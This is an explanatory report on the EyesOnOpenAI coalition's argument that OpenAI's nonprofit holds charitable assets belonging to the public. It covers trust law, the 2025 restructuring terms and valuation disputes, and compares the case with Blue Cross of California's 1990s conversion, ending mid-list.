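# Orson Aguilar's case for an independent foundation from OpenAI's charitable assets

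## What are OpenAI's charitable assets, and what has happened to them?

Orson Aguilar heads LatinoProsperity, a California nonprofit, and helps lead EyesOnOpenAI ("the coalition"), a group of California foundations, nonprofits and labor organizations. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, accumulated wealth under its nonprofit. Aguilar and the coalition argue that this wealth belongs to the public, and they want California to determine its full market value and ensure it goes to a charity with no ties to OpenAI.

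The charity is OpenAI, Inc. (the OpenAI nonprofit), which Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded in 2015. It has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. It still controls the business, which has been a for-profit company called OpenAI Group since the same month.

### Charitable assets and who protects them

A charity's assets are everything of value it holds, including cash, buildings, shares, intellectual property and rights of control, such as the power to choose another company's directors. Cash has been a small part of OpenAI's charitable assets. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes. It also held the power to run one of the world's most valuable technology companies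 and a claim on that company's future profits, neither of which had a market price.

A charitable trust is the legal duty to use a charity's assets only for its declared charitable purpose. The charity may sell what it owns, but it should get fair market value (the price an informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither had to make the deal), and it must use the proceeds for the same purpose. The coalition's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a 29-page request to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites *Lynch v. Spilman*, a 1967 California case, for the rule that all assets of a nonprofit organized and operated for charitable purposes are held for those purposes.

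The state enforces this duty for the public because a charity lacks the named beneficiaries who can take a private trust's trustee to court for misconduct. Its donors normally keep no claim to the money they gave, and its customers have only bought a service. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general has a similar job, which extends to charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has offices in San Francisco, so it had to satisfy both attorneys general. In the memorandum that OpenAI signed in October 2025 with the California Attorney General (2025), both sides agreed that the nonprofit "operates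 and holds charitable assets in California".

### From the 2015 charter to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's founders filed its certificate of incorporation on December 8, 2015. The certificate, as quoted in the petition, makes the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes and bars any part of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any private person. Those purposes were to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit, and to open-source that technology "when applicable." OpenAI later dropped the open-source clause. Backers promised $1 billion, but it is unclear how much of that arrived. Musk gave about $45 million.

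In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to attract investors who would pay for computing power. The coalition says the nonprofit's staff, work product and computing resources moved into the new company. In the coalition's view, this was lawful because the nonprofit's board controlled the company and its assets.

OpenAI also limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The nonprofit controlled the company, but it would receive only a small share of the profits unless OpenAI became enormously profitable. Microsoft's $10 billion investment gave it a right to as much as 75% of profits until it had recovered its money, and the coalition calculated that the nonprofit would get nothing for years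 and then no more than 2%.

The nonprofit's control over OpenAI was tested in November 2023, when its board fired Altman as chief executive. A majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. He returned, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

By the following autumn OpenAI was preparing a conversion, in which a nonprofit or its business becomes a for-profit company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024. On December 6 Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI, citing the "irrevocably dedicated" language and asking how the company planned to move assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. OpenAI published its plan at the end of that month. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company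 whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. It would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science.

Under that plan the nonprofit would have kept only a minority shareholder's powers. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign whose lawyers opposed the conversion, cites reports that the nonprofit's shares would have been worth about $30 billion. That was about 19% of the company at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or about 9% at the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was then trying to raise money.

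The coalition filed its petition on April 9, 2025. On May 5 OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. That is the two offices' own account, but nobody disputes that they were pressing OpenAI at the time. OpenAI also made clear in May that it would remove the profit caps and give the nonprofit ordinary shares instead. Some months later it said these shares would be worth more than $100 billion.

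### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit's 26% stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion at closing. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. They all own the same kind of stock, so the nonprofit's percentage shrinks along with everyone else's when the company sells new shares.

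The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. It gets these shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more of them the higher the price is above that threshold. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so the threshold is a company value of about $5 trillion, or higher if the company issues new shares. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant" but has not said how many shares that is.

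It is hard for outsiders to judge whether this was a fair trade for the old claim on profits above the cap. Not For Private Gain declined to judge, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the details of the caps nor the full terms of the warrant. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, and Delaware hired its own adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. California's agreement not to object relies on information from OpenAI, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, complain that no independent appraiser confirmed this (Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). That is less clear-cut than they suggest, because Delaware hired Moelis to analyze the whole transaction.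 But neither the Delaware announcement nor the California memorandum contains a figure for what the nonprofit gave up.

The nonprofit controls OpenAI Group through a separate security, Class N common stock, which only it holds. This stock gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and also lets it remove them. OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval before it changes its stated mission, sells itself or its material assets, issues more Class N stock, or creates any other stock with a vote on directors. These powers don't depend on the nonprofit's 26% stake. As Aguilar and Bracy observe, it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. However, other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

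The nonprofit's board exercises this control, but at closing seven of its eight directors, including Altman and the chair, Bret Taylor, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not yet named one, with the deadline a month away, and that the two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had taken seats on both boards.

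OpenAI made about 20 commitments to the attorneys general, the most important of which concern safety. When OpenAI Group's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can outperform people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Kolter's committee can halt the release of a model, and Kolter testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. On all other matters, such as lobbying, the directors may weigh the mission against financial returns.

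Other promises in the California Attorney General's memorandum deal with resources and oversight:

- OpenAI Group must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year.
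- The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to sell shares, spend a set amount, or transfer its assets to a separate charity, which is what the coalition had asked for. Bonta reserved all his rights, and Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that his office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

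### Value, spending and the share offering up to December 2026

The first tax filing since the restructuring lists the nonprofit's holdings at about $167 billion on December 31, 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. That makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. A year earlier, it had $14 million on its books. The increase reflects the exchange of unpriced rights for priced shares rather than large donations.

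That figure is now out of date. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). If that valuation includes the new money, the new investors bought about 14% of the company and the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to roughly 22%, worth some $190 billion. Not For Private Gain similarly estimated "close to $200 billion" in September. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in its latest round, the same shares would be worth around $275 billion.

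The nonprofit's grants grew from $7.5 million in 2024 to about $41 million in 2025, when they went to more than 200 organizations. In March 2026, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the nonprofit expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programs, and what it calls AI resilience, meaning preparation for the risks of advanced AI. He said this included early steps toward a $25 billion commitment, for which OpenAI has given no timetable. By early December, the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

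A billion dollars is a lot of grantmaking, but it is only about 0.6% of $167 billion. Most large American foundations must pay out 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion in this case. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity and not a private foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Paying out that much would also be difficult in practice, because nearly all of the wealth is in shares of one company that is not yet publicly traded.

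A public share offering would change that, but OpenAI has delayed it. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to go public. In September Altman said that the company would not rush. By December 1 OpenAI had moved the expected date to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile it is raising money privately. Investors showed less interest than it had hoped, so it cut its target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, of which it had secured about $11 billion by early November.

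An offering would give the nonprofit's ordinary shares, but not its Class N stock, a daily market price and, in time, buyers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power over the board and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

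## Why does Aguilar say the assets belong to the public?

Aguilar's claim rests on the law of charitable trusts, which binds the nonprofit to its charitable purpose but doesn't make the public an owner of OpenAI. Aguilar and the coalition also argue that nobody can rely on OpenAI's board to honor that duty, so a different charity should hold the assets.

### How the campaign began

Aguilar launched the campaign with Fred Blackwell on January 29, 2025, a month after OpenAI published its restructuring plan. Blackwell runs the San Francisco Foundation, one of the country's largest community foundations. In the foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), they and the leaders of 25 other organizations asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI and to seek a court order against the restructuring. They would accept the restructuring only with an independent valuation of the charitable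 assets and governance free of profit-seeking. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, has also spoken for the campaign.

The letter's model was the California health insurers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s and had to fund new charities. Two of the signatories, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, got their money that way.

Blackwell did not object to conversions as such. In KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, he said the coalition wanted the assets "properly accounted for" and wanted an independent entity. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from the same spring, opposed any transfer of control away from the nonprofit.

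More than fifty organizations backed the petition that followed in April. Its argument has five steps:

1. OpenAI's founders dedicated the nonprofit's assets to charity.
2. Those assets include research, staff, shares and control of the business, as well as donations.
3. Private interests gained power over them, through the for-profit arm of 2019 and Altman's return in November 2023.
4. A board tied to the company cannot protect them.
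5. The attorney general should therefore have them valued and moved to independent charities.

OpenAI's lawyers replied on May 15 that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The company had dropped that proposal ten days earlier, but it was OpenAI's published plan when the coalition filed.

### Does a charitable trust exist?

The coalition has the stronger argument on this point. It says that California courts look at both a nonprofit's charter and its conduct, and here the two are consistent. The 2015 certificate dedicated the property to charitable purposes, and the nonprofit's 2018 tax filing described its research and its testimony to Congress as charitable work. The coalition also cites a 1953 decision about the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society, under which a charity must use any property it accepts for its declared purposes, as if the donor had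 written that restriction.

In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the lawyers argued mainly that OpenAI had not broken a trust, though they did not concede that one existed. They said the coalition's cases were different because one involved telemarketers who raised money under false pretenses and two involved charities accused of giving assets to their own members. Those differences matter to whether OpenAI broke its duty but have very little bearing on whether it has one. Five months later, OpenAI signed the memorandum agreeing that the nonprofit holds charitable assets in California.

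The same body of law limits what the public could get. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeals court held that a corporation that had long run a hospital could not use its assets to fund medical clinics, however desirable the clinics were. The coalition cites this case against OpenAI's decision to drop its open-source clause. But the same rule would bind a successor charity, which would have to spend the money on making advanced AI benefit humanity and could not spend it on California's needs in general. The coalition accepts this and asks for charities that can pursue the goals in OpenAI's certificate.

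### What did the nonprofit own?

In the coalition's view, the nonprofit's charitable property included much more than the almost $50 million it received in donations and grants in 2018. It also included the organization, its staff, and the technology they had produced. By 2019 the nonprofit's researchers had built OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing programs that learn by trial and error; GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT; and a team of neural networks that beat world champions at the video game Dota 2.

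OpenAI's lawyers answered that the nonprofit's charitable assets are mainly its shares. In 2019, they wrote, the nonprofit transferred "certain assets" to the for-profit arm and received a capped stake in return, on top of its claim to profits above the investors' caps. The capped stake matched the fair market value of what the nonprofit gave up, according to an independent valuation commissioned by the nonprofit's board. The lawyers concluded that nobody had diverted any charitable assets.

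The most important disagreement between the two sides is whether the 2019 price was fair, because after a fair sale a charitable trust covers the proceeds. When a charity sells a building at a fair price, the buyer owns the building and the charity holds the money in trust. If the 2019 price was fair, the company owns the early research and whatever it later built with investors' money, including ChatGPT, and the trust covers the nonprofit's stake. If the price was too low, the nonprofit may have a claim to more.

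Outsiders can't check the valuation, since OpenAI's lawyers gave neither the valuer's name nor the figure. The coalition also says OpenAI should have reported the transfer to the attorney general. OpenAI says it did, but the document its lawyers cite is a registration renewal from November 2020, about twenty months after OpenAI announced the new company. Aguilar has repeatedly criticized OpenAI's secrecy. In a statement published by the advocacy group Encode AI, he complained that OpenAI held billions in charitable assets while "operating behind closed doors".

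The coalition has overclaimed here as well. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, Blackwell cited "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets". That was roughly what investors thought the whole company was worth, including the parts that belonged to Microsoft, employees and other investors. Staff are also doubtful as a charitable asset, because they can resign, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in November 2023. The case for counting control as an asset is stronger, because the nonprofit plainly had it and a buyer would pay for it.

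### Who had power over it?

The coalition says the nonprofit began losing power when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. OpenAI dropped its open-source clause soon after its partnership with Microsoft began, and Microsoft got the exclusive right to sell access to the technology. In November 2023, employees and investors with large financial stakes reversed the board's decision to fire Altman.

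The *Petition for Attorney General Action* lists the OpenAI directors' complaints about Sam Altman. They said he had misled them about safety processes and had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments by May 2023. He gave up ownership in March 2024. The coalition also writes that the board learned from Twitter about the full release of GPT-2, but this seems to be a mistake, because the article it cites is about the launch of ChatGPT.

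OpenAI replied that Microsoft had never controlled it. Microsoft had a nonvoting observer on the board for less than a year and negotiated its investments at arm's length. OpenAI had also warned investors that the mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit. OpenAI's lawyers said there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had backed Altman for the money. They also cited the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that controls the company behind the Firefox browser, as an ordinary example of a nonprofit working through a business.

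The coalition's argument doesn't require knowing anyone's motives for certain, which is impossible here. The board had the legal power to remove its chief executive but could not make the removal last. That is good evidence that the board's control was weak, but it does little to show that anyone took charitable property, which is the charge OpenAI was mainly denying.

### Can the present board protect it?

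In April 2025 the coalition could argue that the directors were about to give up control of the business. After OpenAI reversed that plan in May, the argument depended on who the directors are. OpenAI's lawyers listed eight independent directors, with careers in business, government and universities, and said the board had adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The coalition defines independence more strictly, as freedom from control by OpenAI's management, investors and for-profit arms.

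The present board does badly on that test because nearly all its members also direct OpenAI Group. "They're tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles," Bell told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Shared directors can help a parent organization control its subsidiary, and they don't by themselves show disloyalty. They become a problem when the two organizations' interests conflict, for instance when the nonprofit has to decide whether to sell shares or how much free access to OpenAI's research to demand.

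The coalition also argued that a public benefit corporation is no substitute for a charity. Under Delaware law, the directors owe the public no duty regarding the company's stated benefit, and only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce the balance between profit and mission. The OpenAI nonprofit is such a shareholder, and it can also replace the directors. Enforcing that balance therefore depends largely on whether the nonprofit's board would ever sue or replace them.

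### The remedy and the price

The coalition asked Bonta for a forensic accounting of everything the nonprofit had received, spent, invested and developed. It also wanted him to sue, block the restructuring until he had resolved its concerns, and have all the charitable assets go to new or existing charities fully independent of OpenAI. It wanted the valuation of those assets to include the right to control OpenAI and to reach at least $97.4 billion, the sum that Musk and a group of investors had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025.

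California law gives the attorney general broad power to investigate charities, including by making people testify under oath and hand over records. The coalition based its case for transferring assets to new charities mainly on a comparison with health insurers. OpenAI rejects that comparison.

OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's offer a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. A better objection was that he was bidding for control, which the nonprofit was keeping. His offer is still useful for comparison. It equaled about 32% of the $300 billion at which investors valued OpenAI that spring. By October, the company's value had risen to about $500 billion, making the nonprofit's 26% stake worth $130 billion. The deal exceeded the coalition's floor by about $33 billion but gave the nonprofit a smaller share of the company. A 32% stake would have been worth about $162 billion. That gap doesn't prove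 that the nonprofit lost out, since it kept control as well as getting the shares.

Neither percentage measures what the nonprofit gave up in 2025, which was its claim on profits above the investors' caps. An invented example shows why such a claim is hard to price. Suppose investors may take the first $100 billion of a company's lifetime profits and a charity gets everything above that. The company offers the charity 26% of its ordinary shares in exchange for this claim. The table compares the shares with the claim, ignoring interest and any discount for risk.

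| Invented forecast of lifetime profits | Whole company | 26% of the shares | Claim above the cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 billion for certain | $100 billion | $26 billion | $0 |
| Even odds of $200 billion or nothing | $100 billion | $26 billion | $50 billion |
| A 1-in-20 chance of $2,000 billion, otherwise nothing | $100 billion | $26 billion | $95 billion |

In the last row, the charity has a 5% chance of receiving $1,900 billion, which is worth $95 billion on average. The company and its ordinary shares have the same value under every forecast, but the charity's old claim could be worth nothing or nearly the whole company. To value that claim, a valuer therefore has to judge how likely enormous profits are, as well as know the company's market value.

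OpenAI's actual terms were more complicated, with different caps for different investors (Microsoft's was apparently $92 billion) and a warrant for the nonprofit as part of the exchange. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, called the end of the caps an enormous loss that the extra equity only slightly offset, because the caps might eventually have brought the nonprofit trillions. That is right if profits that large were reasonably likely, but the nonprofit may have done well if they were very unlikely. The outside valuation the coalition wants would help, but an honest valuer would probably have to give a wide range.

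### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk raised some of these questions in a lawsuit claiming that OpenAI and its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit he had funded into a business. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that he had given the money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", according to Michigan Public (2026). If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

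On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk had argued that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm was created in 2019. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to decide the matter before trial because the facts were in dispute, according to the Daily Journal. The jury's finding was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the trust claim as filed too late. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

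The verdict left open whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust, and even whether Musk's gifts created one. It doesn't appear to limit Attorney General Bonta, because the jury decided when Musk's deadline to sue had passed, and Bonta's office had earlier refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf. Bonta would be acting for the public, and his authority covers all of the nonprofit's charitable assets, whatever the terms of one donor's gifts. His October 2025 agreement not to object to the restructuring is probably a bigger obstacle, although he reserved his rights.

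### How the demand changed

OpenAI tried to win the coalition over as well as rebut it. In April 2025 it appointed a commission to advise on its charitable work, whose members included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union. Aguilar was unimpressed, and said in Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* that the announcement reminded him of the financial institutions of 2008. In May, while OpenAI's lawyers were telling Bonta that the petition echoed the company's competitors, its representatives emailed individual coalition members to propose a partnership built on trust. Aguilar forwarded the email and the lawyers' letter to Obsolete.

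By July 2025 the nonprofit was set to keep control of OpenAI, and Aguilar and Bracy adjusted their demand in a CalMatters commentary, *Why California’s attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI*. Under the petition, all the charitable assets would have moved. They now wanted only the nonprofit assets "unrelated to governance" to go to a new, fully independent charity, after a fair valuation. That charity could spend the wealth, and the existing nonprofit would keep its power to oversee OpenAI, but under a truly independent board.

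Aguilar and Bracy did not say which assets count as unrelated to governance. Ordinary shares fit that description well, since control now rests on the Class N stock. Free access to OpenAI's research and models is harder to classify. They also warned that paying for acquisitions with stakes in the company, as in the nearly $6.5 billion purchase of the hardware startup io, would erode the nonprofit's control. The Class N stock has since protected that control.

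When the restructuring closed, Bell said in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* that the coalition had asked for a fair, independent valuation and independent governance of the assets. Bonta responded in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets "for their intended purpose". He left those assets with the existing nonprofit.

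The coalition wrote to Bonta again in May 2026, during the Musk trial. It asked him to commission an outside valuation before any public share offering and make sure the nonprofit got what it was owed. It also asked him to review whether the nonprofit's governance and its compliance with the 2025 commitments protected against conflicts of interest. The summary of the letter in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) doesn't mention a request for a new charity, but the coalition still describes its goal as keeping the assets under an independent charity.

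The coalition's new evidence included text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, which it said raised questions about whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board. In his own statement, Aguilar cited growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta, and said that "if that is the case" Bonta could not ignore it. Aguilar was right to make this conditional, because the trial ended twelve days later without a finding on the merits.

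In July 2026 Aguilar and Bracy turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates share offerings. The coalition had asked it to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks, and Aguilar and Bracy wrote that it should pause the offering or set conditions on it until OpenAI did so. They now argued that investors were at risk, because if the nonprofit received too little in 2025, a court or regulator could order OpenAI to give it more equity, and people who had bought shares would bear the cost. An agency with no particular interest in charities may consider this argument, but disclosure alone would not move any assets to the nonprofit or out of it.

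Bonta has since acted against OpenAI on safety. On September 29, he served a subpoena in an investigation into incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 15, and in the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

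If Bonta proves those claims, the coalition will have a stronger argument that the nonprofit's board has failed to protect the mission, because the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release. The suit does not determine what the nonprofit should have received in 2025. Neither Bonta nor the Securities and Exchange Commission appears to have replied publicly to the coalition's 2026 requests. Aguilar and Bracy did not say whether the investigation that Bonta's office confirmed to them covers the charitable assets.

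## What happened when Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company?

Blue Cross of California took almost four years to become a for-profit company, from August 1992 to May 1996. Regulators at first asked it for no charitable payment, but it eventually gave about $3 billion to two new foundations. Judith Bell, who now speaks for the coalition, worked on the case as codirector of the West Coast office of Consumers Union, a consumer group that fought the original plan. Her 1996 article in The American Prospect is one of the most detailed accounts of the case, but it is written from a campaigner's point of view.

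### Health Net came first

Consumers Union had been following nonprofits' conversions to for-profit companies since about 1984. Most were health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which provide members' care through a set network of doctors. Many had converted at very low valuations. PacifiCare was valued at $360,000 in 1984, and within a year its stock market value was $45 million. Some regulators had counted only tangible property and left out the brand, the contracts with doctors and the list of subscribers. Executives bought shares at the low price and got rich when the company went public.

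Health Net, a nonprofit California HMO with nearly 900,000 members, announced in 1991 that it wanted to become a for-profit company and valued itself at $104 million. Consumers Union demanded closer scrutiny, and the state's Department of Corporations rejected the figure. Competitors, including Blue Cross, then started bidding for Health Net. It turned them all down, but it had to give $300 million in cash and 80% of the new company's shares to the California Wellness Foundation, a conversion foundation, meaning a charity funded with the value of a nonprofit that became for-profit. By 1996, the foundation's assets were worth between $800 million and $900 million.

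Thirty-three executives bought the other 20% of Health Net for $1.5 million, and those shares were worth about $315 million by April 1996.

### The nonprofit that kept its name and sold its business

Blue Cross of California came close to insolvency in the late 1980s. Its chief executive, Leonard Schaeffer, cut the staff from 6,500 to 3,825, and by 1991 the insurer was earning $159.7 million a year, according to a company history, *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. Schaeffer wanted to raise money on the stock market, but the national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association did not allow a for-profit company to hold the main license to the Blue Cross name.

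He therefore proposed in August 1992 that Blue Cross stay a nonprofit and move its most profitable plans into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. By Bell's account, the subsidiary would get about 90% of the nonprofit's assets. The Department of Corporations approved the plan that winter. In late January 1993 investors bought about a fifth of WellPoint at $28 a share, which brought Blue Cross $517 million.

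Blue Cross kept 80 million shares, about 80% of the company. Each of those shares carried ten votes, while an ordinary share carried one, so Blue Cross held about 98% of the votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Stock Sale May Raise Record $400 Million*. Bell criticized the proposal for offering executives generous stock options. Before the sale, the newspaper reported that Blue Cross had dropped the options after talks with the department, although its managers could still buy shares like anyone else.

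State law required a nonprofit health insurer, in return for its past tax breaks, to give charity the value of any assets it turned into a for-profit business. Blue Cross argued that this applied only when a whole nonprofit became for-profit. It called its own plan a "restructuring", and the department accepted that reading.

### From nothing to $3 billion

Consumers Union and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, said that Blue Cross had found a loophole. In April 1993 state legislators took up a bill to make it pay retroactively. The medical association thought $500 million would be fair. A legislative lawyer wanted a reasonable share of the $2.6 billion at which the stock market valued WellPoint. Phil Isenberg, who chaired the State Assembly's Judiciary Committee, negotiated a settlement that summer for about $100 million, and the bill died. (Accounts differ on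 whether this was a lump sum or $5 million a year for 20 years.)

Gary Mendoza became corporations commissioner in August 1993 and reopened the matter. His department licensed health plans under a 1975 state law, the Knox-Keene Act, so he could take enforcement action against Blue Cross himself. In December he told Blue Cross that the settlement was not enough. He later called its plan to spend $25 million to $35 million on charity in 1994 "wide of the mark by an order of magnitude."

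The table shows how the sums grew. The spring 1994 values are based on an assumed price of $27 per WellPoint share, roughly the price that year.

| Date | Proposal | Approximate value |
|---|---|---:|
| Winter 1992–93 | Plan approved by the department | $0 |
| Summer 1993 | Settlement with legislators | $100 million |
| April 1994 | Mendoza's demand: $100 million and 40% of Blue Cross's WellPoint shares | $960 million |
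| Spring 1994 | Blue Cross's counteroffer: $125 million and 12 million shares | $450 million |
| September 1994 | Blue Cross's new plan: all its remaining assets | More than $2 billion |
| May 1996 | Final deal | $3 billion |

Two events in May 1994 help explain the jump that September. Mendoza wrote to Blue Cross that his department had begun preparing an enforcement action. According to the company history, the national association also changed its rules to let a for-profit company hold the main license. Blue Cross could now convert completely without losing its name, and a complete conversion clearly triggered the duty to pay.

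Public pressure also mattered. Consumers Union campaigned with protest letters, administrative petitions and legal analyses, and unions and the California Nurses Association later joined in. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* also gives much of the credit to WellPoint's political mistakes. The company had insulted a leading legislator, and it had annoyed Governor Pete Wilson by hesitating to join an insurance pool he was promoting.

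The two sides still had to agree on what WellPoint was worth. Blue Cross wanted to use the share price, while Mendoza wanted to invite bids. Schaeffer thought Mendoza was wrong, but a lawsuit would probably have taken years and he did not file one, so no judge ruled on whether the original plan had triggered the duty to pay.

In March 1995 another nonprofit insurer, Blue Shield of California, offered $4.5 billion for WellPoint, then $4.8 billion. WellPoint refused both offers and announced a merger with Health Net's parent company. Mendoza urged WellPoint to reconsider Blue Shield's offer. "The public is an 80 percent holder in WellPoint, in effect," he told the San Francisco Chronicle. The merger collapsed around the end of the year, and in February 1996 WellPoint filed the plan that became the final deal.

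At Blue Shield's higher price, the public's 80% would have been worth about $3.8 billion, compared with $3 billion in the final deal. The foundations didn't necessarily lose $800 million, though, because Blue Shield might not have completed the purchase and WellPoint's shares later rose substantially.

Mendoza's most important achievement was to get the whole 80% stake dedicated to charity. Much of the growth after September 1994 came from the stock market. If Blue Cross's other assets were small, a total of $3 billion implies that each of its old WellPoint shares was worth about $35, up from $27. WellPoint's general counsel had a point when he told Governing that the charities had benefited from the company's good performance, but they could benefit only because they owned the shares.

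### Who would run the new foundations?

The dispute was about how the new foundation would be run and what it could do, as well as money. Under the September 1994 plan, Blue Cross's directors would have run the foundation. It would also have been a 501(c)(4) organization, which can engage in far more political activity than an ordinary 501(c)(3) charity. Consumers Union objected that such a foundation could pay for election campaigns or do research for WellPoint.

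At a public hearing that December, most of the community groups and health organizations supported the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Foundation Proposal Wins Support*. Some wanted safeguards to keep the foundation's money from going to WellPoint. A breast cancer survivor urged the department to approve the plan quickly because women who could not pay for treatment needed the money. Mendoza did not rush his decision, and in July 1995 he sent Blue Cross an eight-page letter insisting on independent charities.

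The national association pushed the other way. It wanted the old Blue Cross directors to hold a large majority on the foundation's board, and it could refuse WellPoint the Blue Cross name. The outcome was a compromise with two foundations:

- The California Endowment is a 501(c)(3) charity. New, independent members made up most of its first board.
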